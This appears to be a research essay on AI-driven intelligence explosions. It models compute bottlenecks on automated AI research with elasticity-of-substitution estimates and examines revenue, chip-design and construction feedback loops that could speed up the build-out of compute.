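People inside the companies don't claim the loop sustains itself yet. Chan and colleagues, who include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, write that the productivity gains have not reached the level needed to trigger an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close. They also note that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

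There is some evidence that AI is improving at the parts of research that have been hardest to automate. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic compared the choices people and AI systems made at decision points in research. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the human researchers half the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time.

The speed-up could rise steeply as AI takes over more of the work. By the same calculation as before, research would go at most 2 to 6 times as fast with half the work automated, and at most 5 to 60 times as fast with 80% automated (own arithmetic). These limits assume unlimited AI labour, so a company would need far more inference compute to approach them.

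## Could a shortage of compute for experiments prevent an intelligence explosion?

If the stock of chips were fixed, a shortage of compute for experiments could prevent an intelligence explosion, but the evidence on whether it would is poor. AI researchers rarely know in advance whether a new method will work, so they test it by training models. A million automated researchers sharing the chips that a few thousand people use today would have far more ideas than they could test. Planning the experiments better would help for a while. But ideas get harder to find, so each further gain takes more experiments, and on fixed compute progress would slow again.

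### Bakers and ovens

Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for a lack of the other, and complements if each needs the other. For a bakery, gas and electric ovens are substitutes, while bakers and ovens are complements. With a single oven, a second baker helps a lot, a tenth helps very little and a hundredth gets in the way. The bakers can pack the oven more tightly or switch to flatbreads that bake faster, but the oven still limits how much bread they can bake.

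Economists describe such cases with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = (αL^ρ + (1 − α)K^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Here Y is the pace of research, L is research labour (human or AI) and K is compute for experiments, all measured relative to today, so each now equals 1. The weight α, between 0 and 1, is the percentage by which 1% more labour would speed up research today. The exponent ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are perfect substitutes at ρ = 1 and complements below 0. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes Y = L^α × K^(1−α), in which extra labour always helps but by less and less. Many studies instead report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is below 1 exactly when ρ is below 0.

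If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and only the compute term remains:

Y → (1 − α)^(1/ρ) × K.

With α = 0.5, ρ = −0.2 and K = 1, this is 0.5^(−5), or 32, so even unlimited researchers would speed up research by a factor of 32 at most. The next table shows how the ceiling falls as ρ becomes more negative. Most of the ceilings come from Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson. I calculated the middle columns.

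| ρ | Pace with 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | None |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The ceiling also depends on a less discussed parameter, α, which is the weight given to compute. Davidson uses 0.5 throughout. Raising α to two-thirds lowers the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 from 32 to 7.6 (own calculation).

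The ceiling rises in proportion to compute. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the ceiling rises from 32 to 80 after one year and 200 after two. At ρ = −0.4, it rises from 5.7 to 14 and then 35 (own arithmetic).

If limited compute caps research effort, adding AI researchers speeds up software progress only temporarily. Suppose that r, the return to software research, is 1.2, which is high enough for self-sustaining acceleration if labour were the only input. Suppose also that ρ is −0.4, software is improving 3-fold a year, and a company suddenly gets unlimited AI researchers. If compute is fixed, software improves about 9-fold in the first year but only 2.1-fold in the second. If compute grows 2.5 times a year, software improves 15-fold in the first year and 4.1-fold in the second, then settles at 3-fold a year. These figures are my own calculations, and they assume no duplicated work and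 no change in the compute each experiment needs.

### Epoch AI's case for a bottleneck

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that a software-only explosion is unlikely because labour and experiments are probably complements. The only estimate it cites is from Oberfield and Raval (2014), who found an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. Epoch AI says that complementarity this strong would stop a software-only explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. An elasticity of 0.7 implies a ρ of about −0.43 and a ceiling of about 5 (own calculation, assuming α = 0.5).

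The second piece of evidence is that, of the software fields Epoch AI has studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each at 3 to 4 times a year. An earlier Epoch AI article, *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, suggests the two might go together because better hardware lets researchers explore more complex algorithms, some of which turn out to be more efficient. But the number of researchers at the leading companies was also growing 2 to 3 times a year, which could instead explain most of the software progress. Epoch AI acknowledges that the similar growth rates of compute and software don't show how strongly research labour and experiments depend on each other.

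Epoch AI also points out that programming libraries and AI coding tools have already automated a lot of research work without dramatically speeding up research. This is evidence that research tasks complement one another, but Epoch AI says it is less direct evidence about experiments. It also predates the coding agents of 2026.

### Davidson's replies

Davidson accepts that compute could become a bottleneck but thinks this would probably happen late. He considers a ρ between −0.2 and 0 most likely, whereas the economic estimates he knows of range from −1.2 to −0.15.

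His first group of replies is about the factory data. In those studies the ratio of labour to capital typically varies about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. A twofold change reveals little about ρ. In the formula, doubling labour alone multiplies output by 1.41 if ρ is 0, 1.40 if it is −0.2 and 1.38 if it is −0.4 (own arithmetic). Yet adding labour without limit could multiply output by at most 32 if ρ is −0.2 and 5.7 if it is −0.4, with no ceiling if ρ is 0. The narrow range of the data is a very good reason to distrust the factory figure, but it leaves no estimate rather than a higher one.

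Davidson adds that studies over longer periods find weaker bottlenecks, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise production around whatever input is plentiful. Fast-thinking AI researchers might do this in days or weeks. That seems optimistic, because finding a new way to do AI research could itself take many experiments.

Another reply is that what matters is the number of experiments, which can rise without more compute because experiments can be small or become more efficient. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability with the same chips. A sceptic can answer that the useful experiments are close in size to the largest training runs. If the compute for the largest training run grows fivefold a year and experimental compute grows 2.5-fold, the number of experiments a company can run at 1% of the size of its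 largest run halves every year (own arithmetic).

Forethought argues that if near-frontier experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should already have slowed, and it hasn't. The number of these experiments that the world can run has fallen a lot over ten years, because training runs have grown much faster than the total supply of compute. However, the world's total may be the wrong measure, because a leading company that spends a steady share of a growing budget on experiments could have kept running as many as before.

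There is some evidence against relying on small experiments. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, May 2025) describes research at the University of Chicago's XLab, which found, roughly, that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. The transformer is a milder case, since the results of Gundlach and colleagues imply that a small experiment would have picked it over the LSTM but badly underestimated how much compute it saves in a large run.

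Davidson also argues that better researchers would choose better experiments and stop the failing ones early. Factory data cover only the effect of adding workers, not of having cleverer or faster ones. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Their median answer was 6 times as fast, which is slightly above the ceiling of 5.7 at ρ = −0.4, even without superhuman researchers. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they suggest that the factory figure is too pessimistic for AI.

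He finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, based on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour. This judgement is his most important and the hardest to check. If compute has a weight of two-thirds, it also fits poorly with his range for ρ, because a ρ of −0.2 then gives a ceiling of only 7.6. Even excellent researchers would have to wait for results. Some experiments depend on the outcome of earlier ones, so they have to run in sequence however many chips are available.

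His last reply is that AI can be improved in several ways, and only one has to avoid the bottleneck. Developers could work on better training data, for example, or on the software tools around a model. Cunningham and colleagues describe how this could produce only a "growth spurt". If the code that runs on the chips achieves 50% of the possible efficiency, improving it can at most double the speed. Once AI researchers had used up the gains that need few experiments, the speed of progress would depend on the gains that need more.

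Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute rises at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware, despite compute bottlenecks. He calls these odds very tentative. Even if growth falls short of that, a much smaller explosion could still happen and be very disruptive.

### What four companies' choices suggest

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the first estimate based on data about AI companies. The data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. The main regressions use 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

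The method relies on changes in prices. A company that wants to do research as cheaply as possible will use more compute per researcher when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. How much more depends on how well compute can replace researchers:

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant,

where K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the average wage and p is the price of compute. If compute halves in price relative to wages, a company with σ at 2.58 will use 6 times as much compute per researcher. With σ at 0.7 it will use only 1.6 times as much (own arithmetic).

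Whitfill and Wu estimated σ in two ways. The first uses total research compute as the input. The second uses the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is proportional to its research compute divided by its training compute. The second method therefore adds training compute to the regression as a control.

| Data | σ with total research compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
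|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute price | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The two main estimates of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, have opposite implications. If σ is 2.58, labour and compute are good substitutes, and the shortage of experiments hardly matters. The other estimate is −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. If σ were 0, labour and compute would be perfect complements, and extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

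The answer depends on whether the scarce input is measured as compute or as near-frontier experiments, because their prices moved in opposite directions relative to wages. Compute became far cheaper, yet companies increased their spending on it relative to staff, as they would if it were replacing labour. Near-frontier experiments became more expensive because frontier models grew so much larger, but companies kept paying for them, as they would if the experiments were essential.

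Which estimate is right therefore depends on whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models, and Whitfill and Wu don't settle this. The first version uses better data. But if it were correct, adding training compute shouldn't change the estimate, and the estimate changes completely.

The last row of the table weakens the first version too. If better algorithms let a chip do more research, the effective price of compute has fallen much faster than its rental price, and the same shift in spending then implies less substitution. The estimated elasticity is 0.89, about one standard error below 1, which implies a ceiling of around 300 times today's pace (own arithmetic, with α at 0.5). Whitfill and Wu call this result qualitatively similar to the main one, although it implies complements where the main one implies substitutes.

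The data are also very rough. Whitfill and Wu used a single press report on how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024 to set research compute at a third of training compute for every company in every year. This assumption weakens the second estimate most. With a fixed ratio, holding training compute constant in the regression also holds research compute constant, so only staff numbers vary (own derivation). The −0.10 is therefore not evidence of how companies adjusted their experiments. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong because it assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

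### Can one value of ρ fit the past?

A strongly negative ρ is hard to reconcile with the history of AI research. Since 2012, the compute available for AI experiments has grown by a factor of perhaps 100 million, and the number of people doing frontier research by a factor of a few thousand. If ρ were strongly negative, either the number of researchers should have become a severe bottleneck since then, or compute should have been one in 2012.

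For example, suppose that ρ is −0.4 and that labour and compute have equal weights today. In 2012, there was 100 million times less compute and about 3,000 times less labour, so the formula implies that doubling the number of researchers then would have sped up progress by only about 1% (own arithmetic), which is hard to believe. If the weights were equal in 2012, researchers would now be so scarce relative to compute that adding more would speed up progress enormously, which is the opposite of what the objection claims.

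This is a strong argument against using total compute with a ρ of −0.4. It is weaker against the version with near-frontier experiments, because their number has grown far less and may even have fallen. Labour and experiments could then have stayed roughly in balance, with labs spending more on compute every year just to keep up with larger models. So the historical argument depends on the same unknown as Whitfill and Wu's estimates.

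### Better software on the same chips

The production function describes a single moment. An explosion depends on what happens over time, as each discovery changes how much the same chips and researchers can do. A simple model of automated research on constant compute includes both effects:

growth rate of A ∝ (A^κ × K)^a × (A^δ × L)^b × A^(−β).

A is software efficiency, and β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The exponents a and b are the weights of experiments and labour. The new terms are κ, which measures how much software efficiency increases the number of experiments a given amount of compute allows, and δ, which measures how much it increases the work of the AI researchers. Doubling software efficiency doubles the number of possible experiments if κ is 1 and leaves it unchanged if κ is 0.

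With K and L fixed, progress speeds up if

aκ + bδ > β.

The next table shows what this requires if experiments have a weight of two-thirds and labour one-third. All figures are own arithmetic.

| Effect on experiments (κ) | Effect on researchers (δ) | An explosion on fixed compute needs r above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 3 | 1 |

In the first row, experiments pose no extra obstacle because better software multiplies both inputs equally. The threshold stays at 1 even if ρ is strongly negative, meaning that one input is a poor substitute for the other. In the bakery analogy, the single oven keeps getting faster. This is the strongest version of Davidson's point about experiments that need little compute, but it holds only if the useful experiments don't grow with the largest models. If they do, better algorithms make the experiment and the frontier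 model more powerful by the same proportion, so a company can run no more near-frontier experiments than before.

A company could avoid this shortage for a time by not building larger models. It could train models of the same capability with less and less compute, so that each experiment would need less, and use the compute it freed up to run more AI researchers. It is an open question whether the company could then reach much greater capability without larger experiments.

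The last row shows what could happen if better software made AI researchers more capable as well as more numerous. Nobody has measured δ, and there is no close historical parallel, because discoveries in other fields don't make the researchers more capable. The model also multiplies the inputs together, as if ρ were 0, so it has no hard ceiling. If ρ were negative and κ were 0, even a large δ would eventually stop helping.

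Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, work through the case in the third row. They estimate that compute accounts for 59–75% of research spending at the leading companies and use two-thirds as the elasticity of research to compute. This divides the effective return by three, which puts all their central estimates below 1. Their estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63. Only the top of their range, 3.21, would still be above 1 after the division.

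Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* also holds compute for experiments constant while AI labour grows in proportion to software. Davidson nevertheless thinks the returns are comfortably high enough for an explosion if ρ is 0. If labour and compute have equal weights, an explosion would then require r to be above 2 (own arithmetic). That threshold is within Eth and Davidson's range of 1 to 4 but above every central estimate in the previous section's table, so his conclusion probably depends on some benefit from smarter researchers or experiments that use less compute.

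If compute keeps growing, failing the test for fixed compute matters much less. The next table shows how fast software grows in the long run when compute of every kind grows 2.5 times a year (own calculation, assuming δ = 1 and no duplicated work). The middle column uses Ho and Whitfill's value of two-thirds. The last column applies when ρ is negative and research has reached its ceiling. κ is 0 in both of these columns.

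| r | Experiments don't limit research | Experiments have two-thirds of the weight, ρ = 0 | Research is at the ceiling, ρ below 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 39 times a year | 2.7 times | 2.1 times |
| 1.2 | Keeps accelerating | 6.3 times | 3.0 times |
| 1.9 | Keeps accelerating | 115 times | 5.7 times |

The last two columns differ in whether ρ is 0 or negative. If r is 1.9 and ρ is 0, a software-only explosion fails, but fast growth in compute would still produce something most people would call an explosion. If ρ is negative, software progress eventually settles within the range of recent estimates, though it could be much faster while research effort is still rising toward its ceiling. The ceiling might also be so high that it hardly matters for the first few years.

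### An experiment that could settle it

The companies could measure the bottleneck directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute, then comparing their progress. This would be expensive with human staff, but a company could use AI agents for the extra labour.

Agents would also allow much larger changes in labour. Doubling a team's labour is too small a change to distinguish between values of ρ, as the factory example shows, but multiplying it by 100 while keeping compute fixed could be enough. The team would work 10 times as fast if ρ is 0, 6 times as fast if it is −0.2 and 3.9 times as fast if it is −0.4 (own arithmetic, with α at 0.5). The agents would have to be good enough to replace human researchers on the work being tested, or a small speedup might only show that they were bad at research.

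Cunningham and colleagues' cheapest option is to ask managers in a survey how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or twice both. The answers would help establish the current weights of labour and compute, but would provide almost no information about the ceiling because they would cover only doublings.

The test also has to show whether experiments must grow with the largest models. A company could give every team the same total compute but limit the size of each team's experiments to, for example, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of its largest training run. It would then try each team's best ideas in a large run. If the ideas from the smallest experiments saved as much compute as the other teams' ideas, the case for a hard bottleneck would be much weaker. Ho and Whitfill propose similar tests, with random compute budgets and checks on whether methods that work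 in small runs also work in large ones. They note that testing at the largest scale takes enough compute for a frontier training run, so very few organisations could do it.

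## Could AI speed up the build-out itself?

Highly capable AI could make compute grow faster than 2.5 times a year, but probably not by much in its first few years. At first, it might only keep growth from slowing. Advanced factory capacity for AI chips will probably run short between 2028 and 2030. After that, new compute can stay on trend only if factory capacity grows about 1.85 times a year, doubling every 13 or 14 months. If capacity instead grows 15–30% a year, it will take two and a half to five years to double. AI would have to make capacity double two to four times as fast to maintain the current rate of compute growth (own arithmetic).

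AI can increase the supply of compute through three feedback loops. The times in the table are rough estimates based on the build times and delays described earlier.

| Loop | What it increases | One turn | Time per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Number of chips bought | Better AI earns or attracts money, which buys chips | 7–10 months if a building is ready, over two years if not |
| Chip design | Computing power per chip | AI designs a better chip, which then runs better AI | About two years or more |
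| Construction | Capacity to make and house chips | AI and robots build factories, power plants and data centres | Several years |

The time per turn matters as much as the gain per turn. A loop that doubles its output every turn multiplies it 16-fold in a year if a turn takes three months, but only 1.4-fold if a turn takes two years (own arithmetic). Ord calls this interval the generation time. His point about cycles with a minimum duration applies here because the loop includes construction.

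### More revenue, more chips

AI revenue is already helping to pay for more compute. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose 3.5-fold between the start of 2026 and August, which is equivalent to six- to nine-fold growth over a full year. Capital spending at the large cloud companies has grown about 1.7-fold a year.

Revenue can grow faster than the supply of chips because revenue per chip can also rise. A company can move chips from research to serving customers, serve more requests per chip with better software, or sell work that customers value more. If the two companies' compute is growing fourfold a year, it grew by a factor of 2.2 to 2.5 over those months, so revenue per unit of compute rose by a factor of about 1.5 (own arithmetic).

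In *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours suggests that a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run and can do a knowledge worker's job might earn $20 or even $200 an hour. Investment in chips would then reach trillions of dollars.

At $20 an hour, a chip running constantly would earn back the full cost of an H100e at Colossus 2, about $32,000, in under ten weeks. Few investments pay back that fast, so lenders would presumably stop worrying about cash flow. But not every chip could earn $200 an hour, because the mid-2026 stock of 33 million H100e would then earn about $58 trillion a year, roughly half of world output (own arithmetic). Competition between AI workers would push the price down long before total earnings got that high.

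Higher spending doesn't immediately produce a matching increase in chips. Suppose buyers tripled their spending in a year when chips would normally offer 1.4 times as much computing power per dollar. They would expect 4.2 times as much new compute. If factories could supply only 2.5 times as much, prices would rise until each dollar bought 17% less compute than the year before, and the extra money would become profit for chip and memory makers (own arithmetic).

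Those profits give suppliers a reason to expand, and high prices divert capacity from phones and laptops, but that capacity is limited. If higher spending made new compute quadruple each year from 2027, AI would need more than the world's entire supply of advanced wafers in 2028, two years earlier than on the present trend (own calculation, assuming factory capacity grows 15% a year).

Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies' revenue has typically grown about threefold a year, but that outside investment pays for most of their spending. Investors can therefore start the loop early, by paying now for what they expect AI to earn later. Today's compute growth of 2.5 times a year thus already includes some of the loop's effect. For compute to grow faster, investors would have to become more optimistic, or revenue would have to beat their expectations.

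### AI that designs chips

Ord notes that Ray Solomonoff in 1985, and later Hans Moravec, wrote equations for an intelligence explosion in which AI labour speeds up Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips.

So far, AI has improved parts of chips, which is still a long way from designing a whole chip. Genewein and colleagues list optimised circuits for production chips and faster algorithms for multiplying matrices among the achievements of current AI systems, citing a 2025 paper by Novikov and colleagues for both. Multiplying matrices is most of what an AI chip does, so a faster method can add useful capacity without new hardware.

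In AI 2027's compute forecast, Dean assumed that AI would improve chip design only slightly, even though AI takes over AI research in that scenario. With AI's help, the average chip would be 2.4 times as powerful as an H100, instead of 2.2 times. That 9% gain equals about five weeks of compute growth at the present rate (own arithmetic).

The small number makes sense because a design takes a long time to reach mass production. Engineers have to check it, send it to a factory, test the first chips and correct any mistakes. Going from logic die to finished product takes about 16 weeks, so a design that needs one correction spends more than seven months in two rounds of manufacturing before volume production starts (own arithmetic). AI could shorten the design work and catch more mistakes in simulation, but the wafers would still take months to make. Nvidia's last two generations went on sale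 nearly two years apart, and work on each began well before the previous one shipped.

A better chip quickly raises the world's total compute once it is in production, because most of that compute is less than a year old. If AI doubled the power of every new chip, on top of normal progress, the total would be 1.6 times its expected size after one year and 1.84 times after two (own arithmetic, assuming new compute otherwise grows 2.5 times a year).

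After this one-off gain, though, growth would return to its old rate. To raise the rate permanently, AI would have to keep chips improving faster. If chips made two years' progress every year, computing power per unit of chip area would grow by a factor of 1.82 a year instead of 1.35, and new compute by a factor of 3.4 instead of 2.5 (own arithmetic). Part of the historical progress came from finer manufacturing processes, which need new machines as well as new designs, so I'd treat 3.4 as optimistic for AI that works only on design.

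### Factories that build factories

A chip maker with unlimited money still has to wait for its suppliers. It needs more lithography machines to make more wafers, and ASML has to expand to build more machines. The first phase of ASML's new site opens in 2029. Machines built there then have to be shipped to a chip factory and start producing chips, which have to be installed in a data centre, so the site will add little compute before 2030.

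Suppliers also have reasons to hold back. A factory takes years to build and many more to pay for itself, so its owner needs demand to last long after the current shortage. If AI spending fell in the meantime, the suppliers who had expanded most would lose most. Suppliers would be less cautious if they saw convincing evidence that AI was about to transform the economy, and less cautious still if large customers paid for the factories.

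Recent experience gives some idea of how fast industry can expand under this kind of pressure without AI managers or a robot workforce. TSMC's advanced packaging capacity grew about 2.2-fold a year in 2024 and 2025 (own arithmetic, from the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges). ASML, which makes far more complicated equipment, plans to expand by 30% a year. SpaceXAI got Colossus 2 past one gigawatt in 13 to 16 months, compared with a typical 25, so urgency alone can nearly double the speed of construction.

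If every link in the chip supply chain could grow as fast as packaging did, and chips kept improving by a factor of 1.35 a year, new compute would triple each year. If chips improved twice as fast, it would quadruple each year (own arithmetic), which is only a little above the range of two to three times a year.

To speed up the build-out much further, AI would have to expand every part of the industry at once, faster than the industry has recently managed. 80,000 Hours expects AI companies to use hundreds of millions of AI workers to increase chip production. These workers could redesign factories, raise the share of chips that work, plan supply chains and write permit applications. But if a two-year project were half such work and half physical construction, AI that did its half instantly would cut the project to one year, and adding more AI workers would not shorten it further (own arithmetic).

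Robots could speed up the physical half, but factories have to make the robots first. The loop is complete only when robots can build most of what goes into a robot factory, a chip factory and a power plant. The largest unknown here is how fast such an industry could double. That depends on progress in robotics, which Genewein and colleagues explicitly leave out of their forecasts.

Local opposition can also slow construction, whoever does the building. Cunningham and colleagues report that at least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled because of it in the first three months of 2026, and that cancellations over three years total $85 billion. That is small compared with AI spending of close to $1 trillion a year. But opposition might grow if robots built power plants at several times the usual speed.

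### Loops that work together

The loops could together sustain an acceleration even if each is too weak to do so alone. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several fields of research that make one another more productive, as when better software helps engineers design chips, in an economy that puts part of its output into further research. In this model, growth becomes explosive if the combined strength of these links exceeds the drag from ideas getting harder to find.

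Cunningham and colleagues apply the result to AI and get a condition with three parts:

software loop + indirect economic loop + direct economic loop > 1.

In the software loop discussed earlier, better algorithms make AI better at finding algorithms. In the indirect economic loop, better AI earns money that pays for training compute and data, which improve AI without new algorithms. In the direct economic loop, the money pays for experiments and AI researchers to find new algorithms.

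Measuring capability by effective compute and leaving out data gives a simpler version:

s + y + (y × k) > 1.

Here s is the strength of the software loop, y is the percentage by which AI budgets grow when effective compute grows by 1%, and k is the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve when research compute grows by 1%.

The earlier estimates give about 0.56 for s. If the return to research is 1 and compute has two-thirds of the weight in research, k is 0.67. Suppose y is 0.3. A 1% gain in effective compute then leads to another 0.56% through better AI research, 0.30% through larger training runs and 0.20% through more research compute. The total is 1.06%, which is more than the original gain, so the next round is larger. With the software loop alone, a 1% gain would lead to a gain of 0.56%, then 0.31%, and later gains would shrink towards zero (own arithmetic).

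With these values for s and k, the threshold for y is 0.26. Nobody has measured y, and estimates vary widely depending on whose budget is used. The next table assumes that better AI caused all the growth in each budget and that effective compute grows by a factor of 8.6 a year, the rate implied by the rise in ECI scores (own arithmetic).

| Budget | Growth | y | Sum of the three loops |
|---|---|---|---|
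| World output | 0.8% over three years | 0.001 | 0.56 |
| Capital spending of large cloud companies | 1.7 times a year | 0.25 | 0.97 |
| Revenue of AI companies | 3 times a year | 0.51 | 1.41 |

The figure for world output comes from a survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment in the past three years, and on average they expected it to raise output by 0.8% over the next three. Executives may well be underestimating AI, but so far its effect on the wider economy has been much too small to drive the loop.

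AI companies' revenue gives the highest sum, but I don't think it shows that an explosion is under way. A company can spend its revenue on chips that would otherwise go to a competitor, but the world can only get more chips by making them. Some of the revenue growth would also have happened without better models, as more businesses learned to use the existing ones. The condition also assumes that compute accumulates in step with the money available to buy it, which stops being true when factories are already at capacity.

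Capital spending is a better guide to the world total, and it gives a result close to 1 only under generous assumptions. This spending also can't keep growing faster than the economy for long. If AI spending stopped rising as a share of world output, the economy would have to grow 79% a year to keep new compute on trend, assuming that performance per dollar improves by a factor of 1.4 a year (own arithmetic).

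A sum above 1 also doesn't determine how soon growth would take off. In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, calibrated to trends in AI progress, AI automates all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. The result holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over tasks fast enough. Ord's objection applies more strongly here, because chips and factories have much longer generation times than software. The simulation is good evidence that a little automation in other sectors can matter a lot, but weaker evidence that growth would take off within six years.

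### Which loop would take off first?

One view is that a software explosion would come first, on existing chips, because a new algorithm can spread through a company's data centres in days, while a new chip factory takes years to build. The build-out would speed up later, directed by AI systems already far more capable than people. This view assumes that software research yields strong returns and that AI needs few extra chips for experiments, and both assumptions are uncertain.

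Others expect a slower explosion that depends on the whole economy. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that the standard theory of growth through research predicts explosive growth if AI can flexibly replace human labour. In that theory, doubling the number of workers and machines more than doubles output, because a larger economy also discovers more ideas. Today, an economy can't readily turn extra output into more workers. If AI could do their work, the economy could reinvest its output in more AI labour, and growth would keep accelerating.

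Some historical evidence supports this theory. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the past million years the human population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. That pattern fits a loop in which more people had more ideas, which helped feed more people. But this loop took many thousands of years, so it is little guide to how fast one made of chips and factories would run.

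The third possibility is steady growth, or a burst that soon runs into physical limits. Genewein and colleagues observe that in finite natural systems, friction usually slows explosive growth long before it reaches a singularity, which produces an S-shaped curve. Ord replies that a curve can rise by many orders of magnitude before it levels off. For chips, the near-term limits look much tighter than that. The four largest American chip designers used about 12% of advanced logic capacity for AI in 2025, so devoting all of it to AI would provide only about eight times as much silicon until new factories opened (own arithmetic).

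I think the money loop will most likely keep running at roughly its present strength, and software will speed up before chip production does. Construction would come last, because it needs both new factories and capable robots. A software explosion might not speed up the other loops right away. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as optimising algorithms, from the broad ones that raise economic output. If AI improved quickly only at narrow abilities, AI research could accelerate while AI revenue, and the number of chips it pays for, grew no faster than before.
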